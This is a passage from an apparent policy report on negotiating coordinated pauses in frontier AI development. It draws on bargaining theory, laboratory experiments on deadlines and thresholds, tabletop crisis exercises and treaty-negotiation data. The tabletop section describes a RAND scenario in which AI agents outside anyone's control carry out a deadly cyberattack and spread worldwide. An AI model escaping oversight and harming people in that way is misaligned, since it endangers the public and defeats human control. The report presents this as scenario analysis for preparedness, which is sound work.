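Similarly, if the gains from cooperating will end on a certain date, the parties settle faster the nearer that date is. Fearon's example is a group of central bankers who intervene together to steady a currency. This supports a rough three-month deal, since few companies would spend two months fighting over a three-month advantage. This argument is weaker if the companies expect the rough deal to become the model for the durable one, because they would then bargain over it as if it were permanent.

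Fearon also let each state keep private how much it loses from having no deal. If these losses are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the whole scale from 0 to 1 is at stake, a state with the highest loss concedes at once, while one near the lowest loss holds out for a long time. Waiting shows that a state's losses are low, because waiting hurts a state with high losses more. The expected delay is about 1/r, where r is the discount rate, or around ten years at a rate of 10 percent. In such cases, a fast agreement requires something other than argument, because a company can always claim that waiting does it little harm.

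The early nuclear arms race may have lasted longer because a ​party in a war of attrition accepts a costly race when it expects the other side to weaken first. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Fearon reads this as war-of-attrition reasoning. A frontier developer with a few weeks' lead and more money than its rivals could reason the same way, as could a government that expects export controls to widen its lead.

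In talks among several parties, a state that holds out risks the others agreeing without it. Fearon cites the negotiations over the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the European single market. When talks with Britain stalled, France and Germany repeatedly hinted that they might set up their own free trade area. The threat of exclusion works when outsiders lose access to something valuable, but in a coordinated pause the outsider gains. Exclusion would deter a developer from holding out only if it also meant losing chips, cloud computing or government contracts.

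### Why a promise may not survive the crisis

Early agreement looks attractive in the war of attrition, but a commitment signed early still has to hold when the trigger is met. Kydland and Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), explained why even a well-meaning government may not do what it announced. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. Once people have built houses there, protecting them is the better policy. People foresee this and build anyway. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan made in advance is no longer the best action when the time comes to carry it out.

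The theory assumes that people look ahead and that the government can easily change course. Both assumptions seem roughly right for AI. A government might announce that it will suspend the licence of any company that trains a model past a certain capability. If a company does so anyway, and its model is useful for finding flaws in foreign networks, the government may prefer to use the model rather than shut it down. Companies that expect this have less reason to stay below the limit. A developer's own promise is even weaker, because its interests differ from the public's from the start and the condition that triggers the promise will probably be met just when its model is most valuable.

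Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules rather than decide case by case. The rules should be simple, so that deviations are obvious, and slow to change except in emergencies. Under that exception, a commitment written for an emergency would be open to change at exactly the time it was meant to bind. Without the exception, the parties could not correct a rule that did not fit the situation.

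Rivals may also cheat on a deal. Fearon's model implies that parties who expect cheating will not bargain seriously, since a deal that nobody will keep is not worth a hard negotiation. They may discuss how to monitor a future deal, announce something vague for political reasons, or not talk at all. The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military decisions would be consistent with a vague political announcement, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case with other possible explanations.

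Researchers who studied negotiations such as the 1978 economic summit in Bonn found few signs that fear of cheating had held up the talks. Fearon points out that these studies mostly covered negotiations the participants took seriously. States that expected cheating may not have negotiated at all. The lack of serious talks on inspecting data centres could therefore mean that governments consider inspection hopeless, rather than easy or unimportant.

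The usual remedy for cheating is retaliation, as when one company resumes work because another did. Retaliation fails if the cheating changes the balance of power. A company that secretly trained through a six-week halt might get so far ahead that its rivals could no longer hurt it by restarting. Political scientists call a version of this the *relative-gains problem*, in which a state refuses a deal that would benefit both sides because it fears the other will use its larger share to extort concessions later. Fearon finds little evidence of this motive in the trade disputes usually cited as examples. The fear is more reasonable between governments that both want AI for their armed forces, and it would block agreement even if both fully understood the danger. Faster detection helps because it limits how far ahead a cheater can get.

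### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

Torges argues that preparation may also make the terms easier to settle, and quotes the political scientist Oran Young to explain why. Negotiators who know exactly which deals are possible immediately try to secure the one that favours them, through strategic moves and by committing themselves to positions. If they don't know, they have to explore together, which makes long stalemates less likely, though they may settle on an arrangement that leaves some of the possible gains unused. Political theorists call this ignorance of the possible deals a veil of uncertainty.

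Fearon's formula gives a rough idea of how much the veil helps. Suppose one deal favours whichever company turns out to be the leader and another favours the laggards. A company that thinks it has a 60 percent chance of being the leader expects to gain only a fifth as much from getting its preferred deal as it would if it were certain. This alone would cut the expected wait to a fifth or less.

But early talks may also produce a standing commitment that lasts for years, which lowers r and makes the terms more worth fighting over. If the difference between the deals falls to a fifth but r falls to a tenth, the expected wait roughly doubles. The parties also lose very little by having no deal before the danger is visible, so they have no reason to hurry. This is the argument from will in formal terms. Once the window opens, the companies disagree more than they did before, but they also lose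 more by waiting. A slow negotiation therefore does less damage before the window than during it, provided that it eventually ends.

The leading American developers are fairly uncertain which of them a commitment would favour, because the lead changes too often for any of them to be confident of being first in a year. The United States and China are less uncertain, since both governments can guess which of them a halt would keep in second place. A company that has already seen an alarming internal result and told nobody is the least uncertain. It could press for terms that favour a leader while its rivals still believed that they might be the ones to benefit.

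### How much to leave open

An early agreement is necessarily an *incomplete contract*, meaning one that does not specify what the parties must do in every situation. Some situations are unforeseeable, and in others a court or an auditor could not verify the facts. The parties can renegotiate when such a situation arises, and they may gain from doing so, but the prospect of later bargaining can also discourage them from preparing. For example, a company that has spent heavily on secure facilities for outside inspectors cannot get the money back, and its rivals can demand concessions before they let the inspections begin.

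The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore developed much of the theory of such contracts. Their paper *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* treats a contract as a list of permitted outcomes. The parties rule out everything not on the list and later bargain freely over what is on it. Shortening the list may strengthen their incentive to invest beforehand, but it leaves them less flexible, and in some situations none of the permitted outcomes will be good. The three companies might rule out releasing the dangerous model and leave open only whether the halt lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. In Fearon's model, halving the distance between the rival deals cuts the expected delay by slightly more than half, so even a partial agreement like this would save time.

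Flexibility can also cause resentment. In "Contracts as Reference Points" (abstract in Klein (2007), *New Paper by Hart and Moore*), Hart and Moore argue that a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. A party that gets less than it feels it deserves, compared with other outcomes the contract allowed, performs less well. A company that wanted a 30-day halt and had to accept 90 days might obey the halt but give the auditor incomplete logs and slow answers. This applies wherever good performance depends on effort that nobody can fully specify, as in inspections of complex AI systems. A single fixed length would cause less resentment but would suit the circumstances less well.

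Both papers address parties who can hold each other to the contract. Developers in one country could rely on a court only if competition law allowed their agreement, and no court has authority over both the American and Chinese governments. An agreement between those governments to rule something out lasts only as long as neither gains much by reopening it.

Escape clauses let parties temporarily set aside promises that become too hard to keep. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models governments that cannot predict how strongly domestic industries will press them for protection. A government that invokes an escape clause accepts a penalty fixed beforehand. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too large, they break the agreement when the pressure becomes too strong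 to resist. The clause also makes the agreement easier to reach, because governments need not fear being stuck with bad terms.

The model assumes a continuing relationship, in which a government pays because it wants the others' future cooperation. That suits routine commitments among AI companies, such as sharing test results. It works poorly for a pause if one company can do irreversible harm, or take an unbeatable lead, in the weeks when it has suspended its obligation, because no later payment would restore the others' position. An escape clause for a pause would have to require the company to give notice and accept inspection before it resumed work. It would also have to release the other companies from the pause at the same moment.

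*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, explains why states often set an end date for a treaty or plan to renegotiate it. In its model, states are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains, learn more as it operates, and can adjust the terms at a cost. A limited term lets them start without permanently accepting an unknown division. The main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ran for 25 years from 1970 before its members decided in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. Those states had years to learn how the treaty worked, but AI developers would have to schedule revisions every few months to keep up with their models, and a revision that fell during a crisis would turn into crisis bargaining. They could reduce that risk by agreeing that the old terms remain in force until everyone has accepted new ones.

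### A worked comparison

The calculation below, made for this report as an illustration, compares negotiating from scratch with relying on a prepared commitment. Its inputs are assumptions rather than measurements.

Let a joint halt be worth V if it is in force for the whole window, which has length T. A halt that begins a quarter of the way through is worth three quarters of V, and so on down to nothing at the end. The time until the parties reach a deal is random, with median m, and the chance of agreement per day stays constant for as long as they keep talking. This is the pattern in Fearon's war of attrition. The constant rate is k = ln 2 / m, and the chance that they have agreed by time t is 1 − e^(−kt). Averaging this chance over the window gives the value of crisis bargaining:

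B = V[1 − (1 − e^(−kT)) / (kT)].

A prepared commitment starts at once. It fits the crisis with probability f. If it does not fit, it does damage worth L, perhaps because it stops defensive work that the crisis requires. Its value is

X = fV − (1 − f)L.

With f = 0.6 and L = 0.5V, X is 0.4V however long the window is. Companies might ignore or dispute the commitment, so the last column of the table assumes that it holds only half the time, and that when it fails the parties spend a third of the window in dispute before they bargain from scratch.

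| Length of window | Chance of deadlock | Crisis bargaining | Commitment that always holds | Commitment that holds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m/3 | 79% | 0.11V | 0.40V | 0.22V |
| m | 50% | 0.28V | 0.40V | 0.27V |
| 4m | 6% | 0.66V | 0.40V | 0.38V |

If the median negotiation took six weeks, these windows would last two weeks, six weeks and almost six months. A commitment that always holds beats bargaining if the window is shorter than about 1.6m (nearly ten weeks). If the commitment holds only half the time, the break-even point falls to about 0.9m (between five and six weeks). At T = m, this less reliable commitment and bargaining are practically equal, at 0.27V and 0.28V respectively.

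The probability of a good fit matters as much as the length of the window. With the same L, a commitment that always holds needs a 40 percent chance of fitting to beat bargaining in the shortest window, 52 percent in the middle one and 77 percent in the longest.

Renegotiation changes the result more than either. Suppose the parties notice a misfit before it does any damage, lose a third of the window and then bargain. At T = m, the commitment is worth 0.65V if it always holds and 0.39V if it holds half the time. This case is optimistic because it assumes that the parties recognise the misfit quickly and that a company benefiting from the ill-fitting terms agrees to reopen them.

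The calculation probably undervalues bargaining in short windows because it keeps m fixed, whereas in Fearon's model parties settle faster when the gains will soon disappear. In the shortest window, they would have to settle about five times as fast for bargaining to match the commitment that always holds. They might manage that when agreeing on the length of a halt, but hardly when hiring auditors and arranging access to data centres. Laboratory experiments can test whether people settle faster under a deadline.

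Other omissions favour bargaining. In the model, a deal negotiated during a crisis always suits the crisis, and everyone complies with it. In practice, a hurried deal may be as badly designed as an old one, and companies that would break an earlier commitment might also break a new one. The calculation also treats preparation as either working or having no effect, but a failed commitment may leave behind a draft, a list of data centres or people who know each other, any of which could shorten later talks. It might instead leave a grievance that lengthens them.

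The parties also would not know T. A chance of a very short window lowers the value of bargaining more than an equal chance of a long one raises it, because each extra unit of time adds less value than the last. If the window is equally likely to last m/3 or 5m/3, bargaining is worth 0.26V, slightly less than the 0.28V when both sides know they have exactly m. Finally, V is the benefit to everyone, but each company decides according to its own share. A commitment worth 0.4V to the world may leave the company that has to stop first worse off. The value of m can at least be measured, because governments have left dated records of how long they took to agree.

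## Experiments on deadlines, conditional promises and simulated AI crises

When time is short, crisis bargaining can compete with a prepared commitment only if people settle faster under tighter deadlines. Laboratory researchers study this by giving bargainers something to divide and a time limit. They have also tested promises that depend on what other people do, and contracts that vary in how much they leave unspecified. These studies compare conditions carefully, but the stakes are small and most participants are students. Exercises in which officials act out an AI emergency have more suitable participants but no control group.

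### Deals at the last minute

In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker gave pairs of people a fixed time to agree on how to divide the chances of winning a cash prize. Agreements were concentrated just before the deadline. Changing the bargaining conditions affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

People with more at stake behave similarly. Williams (1983) found that 70 percent of court cases in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 percent on the day of the trial. Karrass (2015), whose firm trains negotiators, describes an experiment in which 120 professional negotiators had an hour to reach a deal. Many settled with minutes or seconds left. His account is informal and he doesn't report how many deals were late, but it suggests that experience does not remove the effect.

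One reason to wait is that the last possible offer leaves the other side no time to counter. If both sides try to make that offer, some negotiations will run out of time.

Players in a game like this lose nothing by waiting until just before the deadline, because the prize doesn't shrink. In a window for a halt, the halt loses value each day it is delayed, but the companies bear only part of that loss, so they might still wait.

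A late deal would then be worth very little. Suppose the companies have an 80 percent chance of agreeing before the window closes, with half of their possible deals spread evenly over the window and the other half in its last 5 percent. On the scale of the worked comparison, these talks are worth 0.21V, less than the 0.28V for talks with only a 50 percent chance of success but no rush at the end.

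An earlier deadline would help. If the same companies had to finish in the first third of the window, and their deals followed the same pattern within that third, the talks would be worth 0.60V. They would be worth 0.38V even if the chance of agreement fell to 50 percent. But companies can extend a deadline they have set for themselves. A law could enforce the deadline by freezing the disputed work from, say, the tenth day unless the companies had agreed on something else. Settling that date beforehand would be much easier than settling all the terms of a pause.

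### When time pressure helps

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) combined the results of earlier studies and found that negotiators under high time pressure were more likely to make concessions, cooperate and reach agreement than those under low pressure. This is evidence against the worked comparison's assumption that the usual length of a negotiation is fixed.

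Time pressure changed negotiators' behaviour more when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple. It had less effect when the opponent was inflexible and bargained hard. It also did less to make negotiators cooperative when they had incentives to perform well.

In a later experiment, *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, more pairs failed to agree when they had less time, and fewer settled on an equal split. Time pressure barely changed their opening proposals or concessions. The increase in failures was larger among pairs whose opening proposals conflicted more. One plausible explanation is that these pairs conceded at their usual pace and ran out of time before closing the larger gap.

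The two findings are compatible if pressure helps parties who start close together and hurts those who start far apart. Two companies that open by proposing halts of 30 and 45 days might quickly agree on a length in between. If one wants a week and the other a year, a two-week deadline could end the talks without an agreement.

*Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports an experiment with the payoffs of a game of chicken, in which each side does best if the other gives way and both do badly if neither does. Time pressure made people less competitive when they bargained only for themselves. This effect depended on accountability, so it can't be assumed for people bargaining on behalf of constituents. The head of an AI company answers to a board and investors, and a diplomat answers to a government, so the result is probably more relevant to a coordinated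 pause than the average effect in the meta-analysis. However, it comes from a single experiment.

Hurried talks may also produce worse deals. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) proposes that time pressure makes people less willing to think through information and more reliant on rules of thumb. They then miss agreements that would serve both sides better, such as trades across issues. For example, an AI developer might accept a longer halt if a rival helped with its security. But the two could easily miss that trade if they argued only about the length of the halt and never learned that their priorities differ.

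A coordinated pause has most of the features that make deadlines less helpful in negotiations. It is complicated, the money at stake is enormous, and at least one rival may refuse to compromise because the pause would end its best chance of catching up. Companies can reduce the complexity in advance by agreeing on how to give notice, who inspects and what work the pause covers. They could then have little left to negotiate before the deadline except how long the pause lasts.

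If bargainers fill whatever time they have, they may spend much of an ordinary negotiation waiting rather than working. Talks with such a narrow scope might therefore achieve even the fivefold speed-up needed to fit the shortest window in the worked comparison.

### Promises that depend on the others

Agreeing to a halt is difficult partly because each party fears being the only one to stop. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) studies a procedure that removes this risk. Each member of a group states the smallest total number of contributors at which they are willing to contribute. The procedure collects contributions only from people whose conditions are met.

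Suppose each of five developers gives up 10 if it halts, and each one that halts provides a benefit of 4 to all five, including itself. A developer that halts alone loses 6. If two halt, each loses 2, but if three halt, each gains 2. A developer that offers to halt only if at least three do, counting itself, can therefore never end up worse off than if nobody had halted. Reischmann and Oechssler call such offers unexploitable.

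If all five make this offer, all of them halt and each gains 10. But if one developer withdraws its offer, the other four still halt, and it gains 16 without halting itself. Developers can remove this incentive by each offering to halt only if all five do. Any developer that withdraws then ends the halt for everyone and loses its own gain of 10.

Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if people make only unexploitable offers, and keep changing them whenever they can do better, every stable outcome is *Pareto efficient*, meaning nobody could gain without somebody else losing. This doesn't guarantee that everyone contributes. In the example, a halt by four developers is also efficient, because the fifth would be 6 worse off if it joined. If the technology is dangerous, the fifth developer's continued work could defeat the purpose of the halt.

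The procedure also seems to work with real people. Reischmann (2015), in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision*, found that laboratory groups contributed more under it than when each member simply decided whether to give. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, extended the approach beyond all-or-nothing contributions, so a company could, for example, offer to halt for longer if the others did too.

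Anthropic's June 2026 statement about pausing alongside its rivals is an informal offer of this kind. In the laboratory, however, the rules make such offers binding, so nobody can back out once the others have met the condition. Players also repeat the game, so they can learn what the others will accept, whereas a crisis may give developers only one attempt.

Developers could get some of that practice beforehand by filing conditional offers with a regulator every few months. The regulator could tell them whether the offers were compatible without revealing who had asked for what, so they would find out early if one rival's condition made a general halt impossible. An arrangement to carry out the offers would still need protection from antitrust law.

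### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Conditional promises usually rest on the assumption that the parties know how much cooperation they need. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when they don't. Groups of ten people could pay into a common fund, and everyone suffered a loss if the total fell below a threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was 150 units, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200.

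Knowing the threshold made it much easier to cooperate to avoid the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but uncertainty about the location of the threshold caused cooperation to collapse.

A simplified version with three companies shows why. Suppose they can prevent a disaster if together they do enough weeks of repair work. A company loses 1 point for each week it works, and every company loses 20 points if the total is too low. If everyone knows that the job takes 30 weeks, they can promise ten each. A company that skips its last week saves 1 point but loses 20, so it is better off finishing.

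Now suppose the companies know only that the job takes between 15 and 45 weeks, with every length equally likely. Within that range, each extra week of work reduces the chance of disaster by one thirtieth. That reduction is worth 0.67 to the company doing the work, less than the cost of 1, but it is worth 2 to the three companies together. Each company would therefore like the others to do the extra work, and cooperation breaks down even though all three would benefit from it. If the range were narrower than 20 weeks, an extra week would again be worth more than its cost to the company doing it.

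In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg calculated a dividing line of this kind for their game and predicted that groups would succeed if uncertainty was small enough to keep them inside it and fail if uncertainty was larger. The results strongly supported the prediction, and behaviour changed sharply around the line. Better testing of AI models could therefore have little effect for years and then suddenly make cooperation much easier, if it narrowed the parties' disagreement enough.

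*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* compares several kinds of uncertainty about the threshold. All the groups that knew the threshold succeeded. Uncertainty generally reduced success, most of all when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Frontier AI developers currently face this harder case, because nobody has reliable odds for the level of capability at which a model becomes catastrophic. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly, which favours early public commitments, even imprecise ones.

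Proposals and pledges become less reliable when the threshold is uncertain. When Barrett and Dannenberg told groups the exact threshold, people's proposals, pledges and contributions were closely related. When the threshold was uncertain, people pledged less than they had proposed for the group, then contributed less than they had pledged. In related experiments, people still contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so a vague warning of danger is more useful than no warning.

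A trigger can't fully solve this problem, because developers who agree to stop at a certain test score will still be uncertain about where the danger begins. A company that believes the danger lies far above the agreed score will still be tempted to continue. A large fixed penalty for continuing past the score would recreate the certain loss that made cooperation work in the laboratory, though someone would need the legal power to impose it.

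In these experiments, everyone also suffers equally if the group fails, and contributing only costs the players money. A developer that keeps working during a pause may gain a lasting lead, so it is probably more tempted to defect than the players were. The players' potential losses were also tiny compared with those from a catastrophe. As the arithmetic above implies, a greater shared loss would allow companies to cooperate despite more uncertainty, but only if they believed the loss would fall on them.

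### Fixed terms and flexible terms

Hart later helped test the trade-off between misfit and resentment that he and Moore had predicted. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) had participants trade as buyers and sellers, who signed contracts before they knew whether the seller's costs would be high or low. A rigid contract fixed one price, while a flexible contract set a price range from which the buyer chose once the costs were known.

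The seller then chose the quality of the product. Delivering lower quality, which Fehr and colleagues call shading, hurt the buyer without earning the seller anything, so a purely self-interested seller would not have done it. On standard economic assumptions, the flexible contract should have been better, because it also allowed trade when costs were high.

Fehr and colleagues report significant shading, where sellers deliberately deliver lower quality, under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones. People often chose rigid contracts even though these made some trades impossible. Sellers mainly resented a poor outcome when the contract had also allowed a better one.

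In the original experiment, sellers competed for the contract, which seems to have made its terms feel legitimate. In the follow-up, *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found that a contract no longer set people's expectations in this way when its terms did not come from a competitive process. A few AI developers negotiating a pause, or two governments negotiating a treaty, have no alternative partners to choose from. Fixing the length of a pause in advance may therefore do less to prevent resentment than the first experiment suggests, though it would still save bargaining time.

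Rigidity also did little harm in the laboratory. When a fixed price didn't suit them both, the two people didn't trade and moved on. But if a halt ended after 60 days while the danger continued, the parties would have to renegotiate the terms with whoever benefits from ending it.

### Officials act out an AI crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of two-hour exercises called Infinite Potential. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. Players respond to a crisis in two turns, and the situation usually gets worse between turns. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers the scenario with the most players among the series' published reports. In ten exercises, 119 officials, analysts and subject experts faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI.

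*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated crisis in which attribution was the main obstacle. Fifty people, 17 of them current or former American officials, played the president's senior national security advisers in four runs. In the first turn, a cyberattack through vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

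In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. A standby agreement between the two governments would not have solved this problem, because the Americans would not have activated it while they suspected China of the attack.

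The players found measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures would suit an early commitment because they don't depend on attribution. Preparation would also have to include the means to carry them out. In all four runs, players tried to shut down affected systems but doubted that the government could do so. They didn't know which systems were vulnerable, and would have needed help from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad.

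Players also wanted a detailed response plan and said that the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for one. This is limited evidence for the value of preparation, because people placed in a crisis without a plan will naturally ask for one, and the exercise could not show whether a plan would have worked. A proper test would compare the actions of groups given a prepared agreement with those of groups given none, and would include some scenarios that the agreement did not fit.

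Another RAND scenario shows how disagreement inside one government can prevent talks with another. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs in which China announced a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, within 12 months. An American company then claimed that it had already built AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up American work. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

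The players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who thought that whoever reached AGI first would have a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Twelve months is much longer than the weeks in the running example, but time alone would not have settled what the players wanted from China.

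European officials had similar difficulties with triggers and information. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Fifteen to twenty senior officials played the national cabinet in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. Their government had funded the model's developer, so acting against the company would have meant admitting their own mistake and damaging a national champion.

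The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time arguing over whether they were in one. They also depended on the developer for information about its model's risks. In the second turn, another company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which removed the government's leverage over the first developer. International cooperation was necessary by then, but negotiations were too slow. The officials wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance and international arrangements that could start quickly.

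Their experience fits the threshold experiments fairly well, since people who can't agree on where the danger begins find it hard to act together. But the organisers wrote the second turn so that national measures would no longer be enough. The slow diplomacy in the exercise is therefore not independent evidence of how slow real diplomacy would be.

The RAND exercises described above put all the players on one side, so they could not test whether rivals would reach an agreement. In a half-day simulation at Georgia Tech, faculty members played rival governments and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, during biological threats, cyberattacks and rising international tension. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise that gathered opinions from people in government, universities and business rather than simulating bargaining.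 The report calls for immediate preparation for the hardest scenarios.

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about an AI race in which players typically form four teams, some of them governments such as China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the game's developers found that companies generally started racing and often neglected safety internally while emphasising it to governments. Governments that thought they were behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, so a failed negotiation in such a game can lead to something worse than the status quo.

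In one game with five players, the American team tried to arrange cooperation on safety research and an international agreement to stop advanced AI development. China's player had put large resources into secret moves from the start and had gained a strong advantage in cyber operations. Any agreement would have had to cover China's earlier secret moves as well as each side's later actions.

Tabletop games by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, also depend heavily on what the scenario assumes. One version gives the United States an unusually worried and competent leadership that arranges an international pause. This helps find problems with running a pause, but it assumes the political will to start one. After another game, one participant thought China was in a difficult position and might have done better by pressing for a deal early.

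## How long international agreements take to negotiate

Unlike simulated negotiations, real ones leave dates behind, and researchers have timed several hundred of them.

The length of a negotiation depends on which endpoint is used. The parties first agree on a *text*. The text then acquires *legal force*, usually when enough governments have ratified it. It reaches *working operation* when people are doing what it requires, for example when inspectors enter a building. The gaps between these stages can be long. *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025), a chart from the investment firm Apollo that credits its figures to the Peterson Institute for International Economics, reports that American trade deals take an average of 18 months from launch to signing and 45 months from launch to implementation. The three companies in the running example could skip ratification, but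 after signing they would still have to arrange for auditors to access the computers.

### Trade talks and other treaties

Trade agreements have the best records of negotiating time. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, timed 88 regional agreements from 1988 to 2009, from the announcement of talks to the announcement of a deal. The average was 28 months. Talks took longer when they involved more countries or spanned more than one region. The estimates imply that going from two parties to three lowers the chance of finishing in any given month by about 23 percent, and that spanning more than one region halves it. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. Countries that exported more to each other did not finish noticeably faster, so having more at stake doesn't seem to have sped up the talks.

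Moser and Rose also see global trade rounds taking longer when more countries take part, though the pattern is rougher. The 1947 round took 23 countries six months, while the Uruguay Round took 123 countries 91 months. But the 1951 round took 38 countries only seven months, and the 1956 round took 26 countries 16 months. The later rounds also covered many more subjects, which probably slowed them as much as the extra delegations did.

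*Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) covers 198 trade negotiations since 1990, timed from the start of talks to signature. They took a mean of 911.5 days and a median of about 645. India and Sri Lanka took 26 days, while Australia and South Korea took almost 14 years. The ratio of mean to median is close to what a constant daily chance of agreement would produce, so the worked comparison's use of that assumption is reasonable for trade talks. Under that assumption, a trade negotiation has about a 4 percent chance of finishing within six weeks and a 32 percent chance within a year. Those odds are too pessimistic for an emergency, because trade ministers can wait and their agreements cover far more than a 60-day halt would.

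The final version of the analysis measured how far each trade agreement went beyond what its members had accepted in earlier ones. Among democracies, a ten-percentage-point increase in that measure added about 279 days to negotiations. Almost everything in a first agreement to halt AI work would be new. Signing smaller agreements earlier, such as one on sharing test results, might save time later by leaving fewer new terms to accept.

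An end date also seems to shorten negotiations. In a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with one (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*). This fits Fearon's model and supports the idea of a rough three-month deal. However, states may choose fixed terms for easier subjects, which would account for some of the difference.

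Evidence on treaties outside trade is thinner. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, assembled a database of 170 negotiations because so little systematic data existed. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, examined 168 agreements and found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, security agreements took longer to negotiate and other agreements took less time. An AI treaty could count as either, because governments want the technology for their armed forces as well as their economies, so it is hard to say whether a United Nations body should propose the first draft or leave that to the United States and China.

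### Deadlines in peace talks

Peace talks resemble crisis bargaining more closely than trade talks do, because delay can lead to deaths. In *Time to Agree*, Pinfari (2011) compared 68 episodes of negotiation in territorial conflicts after the Cold War. Time pressure sometimes accompanied broad agreements, but durable settlements occurred only when time pressure was low or absent. Pressure did the most harm when decision-making was complex and the parties had many issues to settle.

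In his thesis, Pinfari (2010) contrasts two American-led summits. Three weeks of talks at Dayton in 1995 ended the war in Bosnia, while Israeli and Palestinian leaders left Camp David in 2000 without an agreement. He concludes that time pressure works in such talks only when mediators apply it to a narrow, well-defined deadlock. His conclusion fits the laboratory results and is another reason to leave only the length of a pause to be negotiated in a crisis.

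Pinfari also examined conflicts in Bougainville, in Papua New Guinea, and Casamance, in Senegal. He finds that low time pressure can make a settlement last by letting rebel factions agree among themselves before the official talks. American AI companies would likewise need a common position before their government could offer China a halt on their behalf, and they could hardly work one out in the first week of a six-week window. Durability matters less for a halt than for a peace settlement, because a halt has to last only until the repairs are finished.

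### Six agreements made under pressure

The day counts below start from the date in the second column. If an agreement required no new equipment or inspections, the table treats it as operating from the day it entered into force.

| Agreement | Clock starts | Days to text | Days to legal force | Days to working operation | Groundwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | End of the Cuban missile crisis, 28 October 1962 | 235 | 235 | 306 | American and Soviet proposals from earlier in 1962 |
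| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Start of the Moscow talks, 15 July 1963 | 10 | 87 | 87 | Almost five years of test-ban talks; a Western draft from 1962 |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | 153 | 184 | 184, for the first members | International guidelines from 1985 |
| Convention on assistance after nuclear accidents | Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | 153 | 306 | 306, for the first members | International guidelines from 1984 |
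| US–Russian framework on Syria's chemical weapons | Attack on Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | 24 | 37 | 41 | A global treaty with a working inspectorate |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Declaration of the COVID-19 emergency, 30 January 2020 | 1,937, without its annex | Not in force in November 2026 | Not operating | International Health Regulations; a 2011 scheme for sharing influenza viruses |

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Both governments had already proposed better communications in disarmament drafts, and neither had anything to lose from a direct line. Yet after the crisis they took almost eight months to sign a short memorandum establishing the hotline, and another ten weeks to get the teleprinters working. The recent American–Chinese agreement on a channel for AI incidents is similarly modest.

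American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days, but their governments had been discussing a ban since October 1958. Counting from the end of the Cuban missile crisis, they took 270 days to agree on the text.

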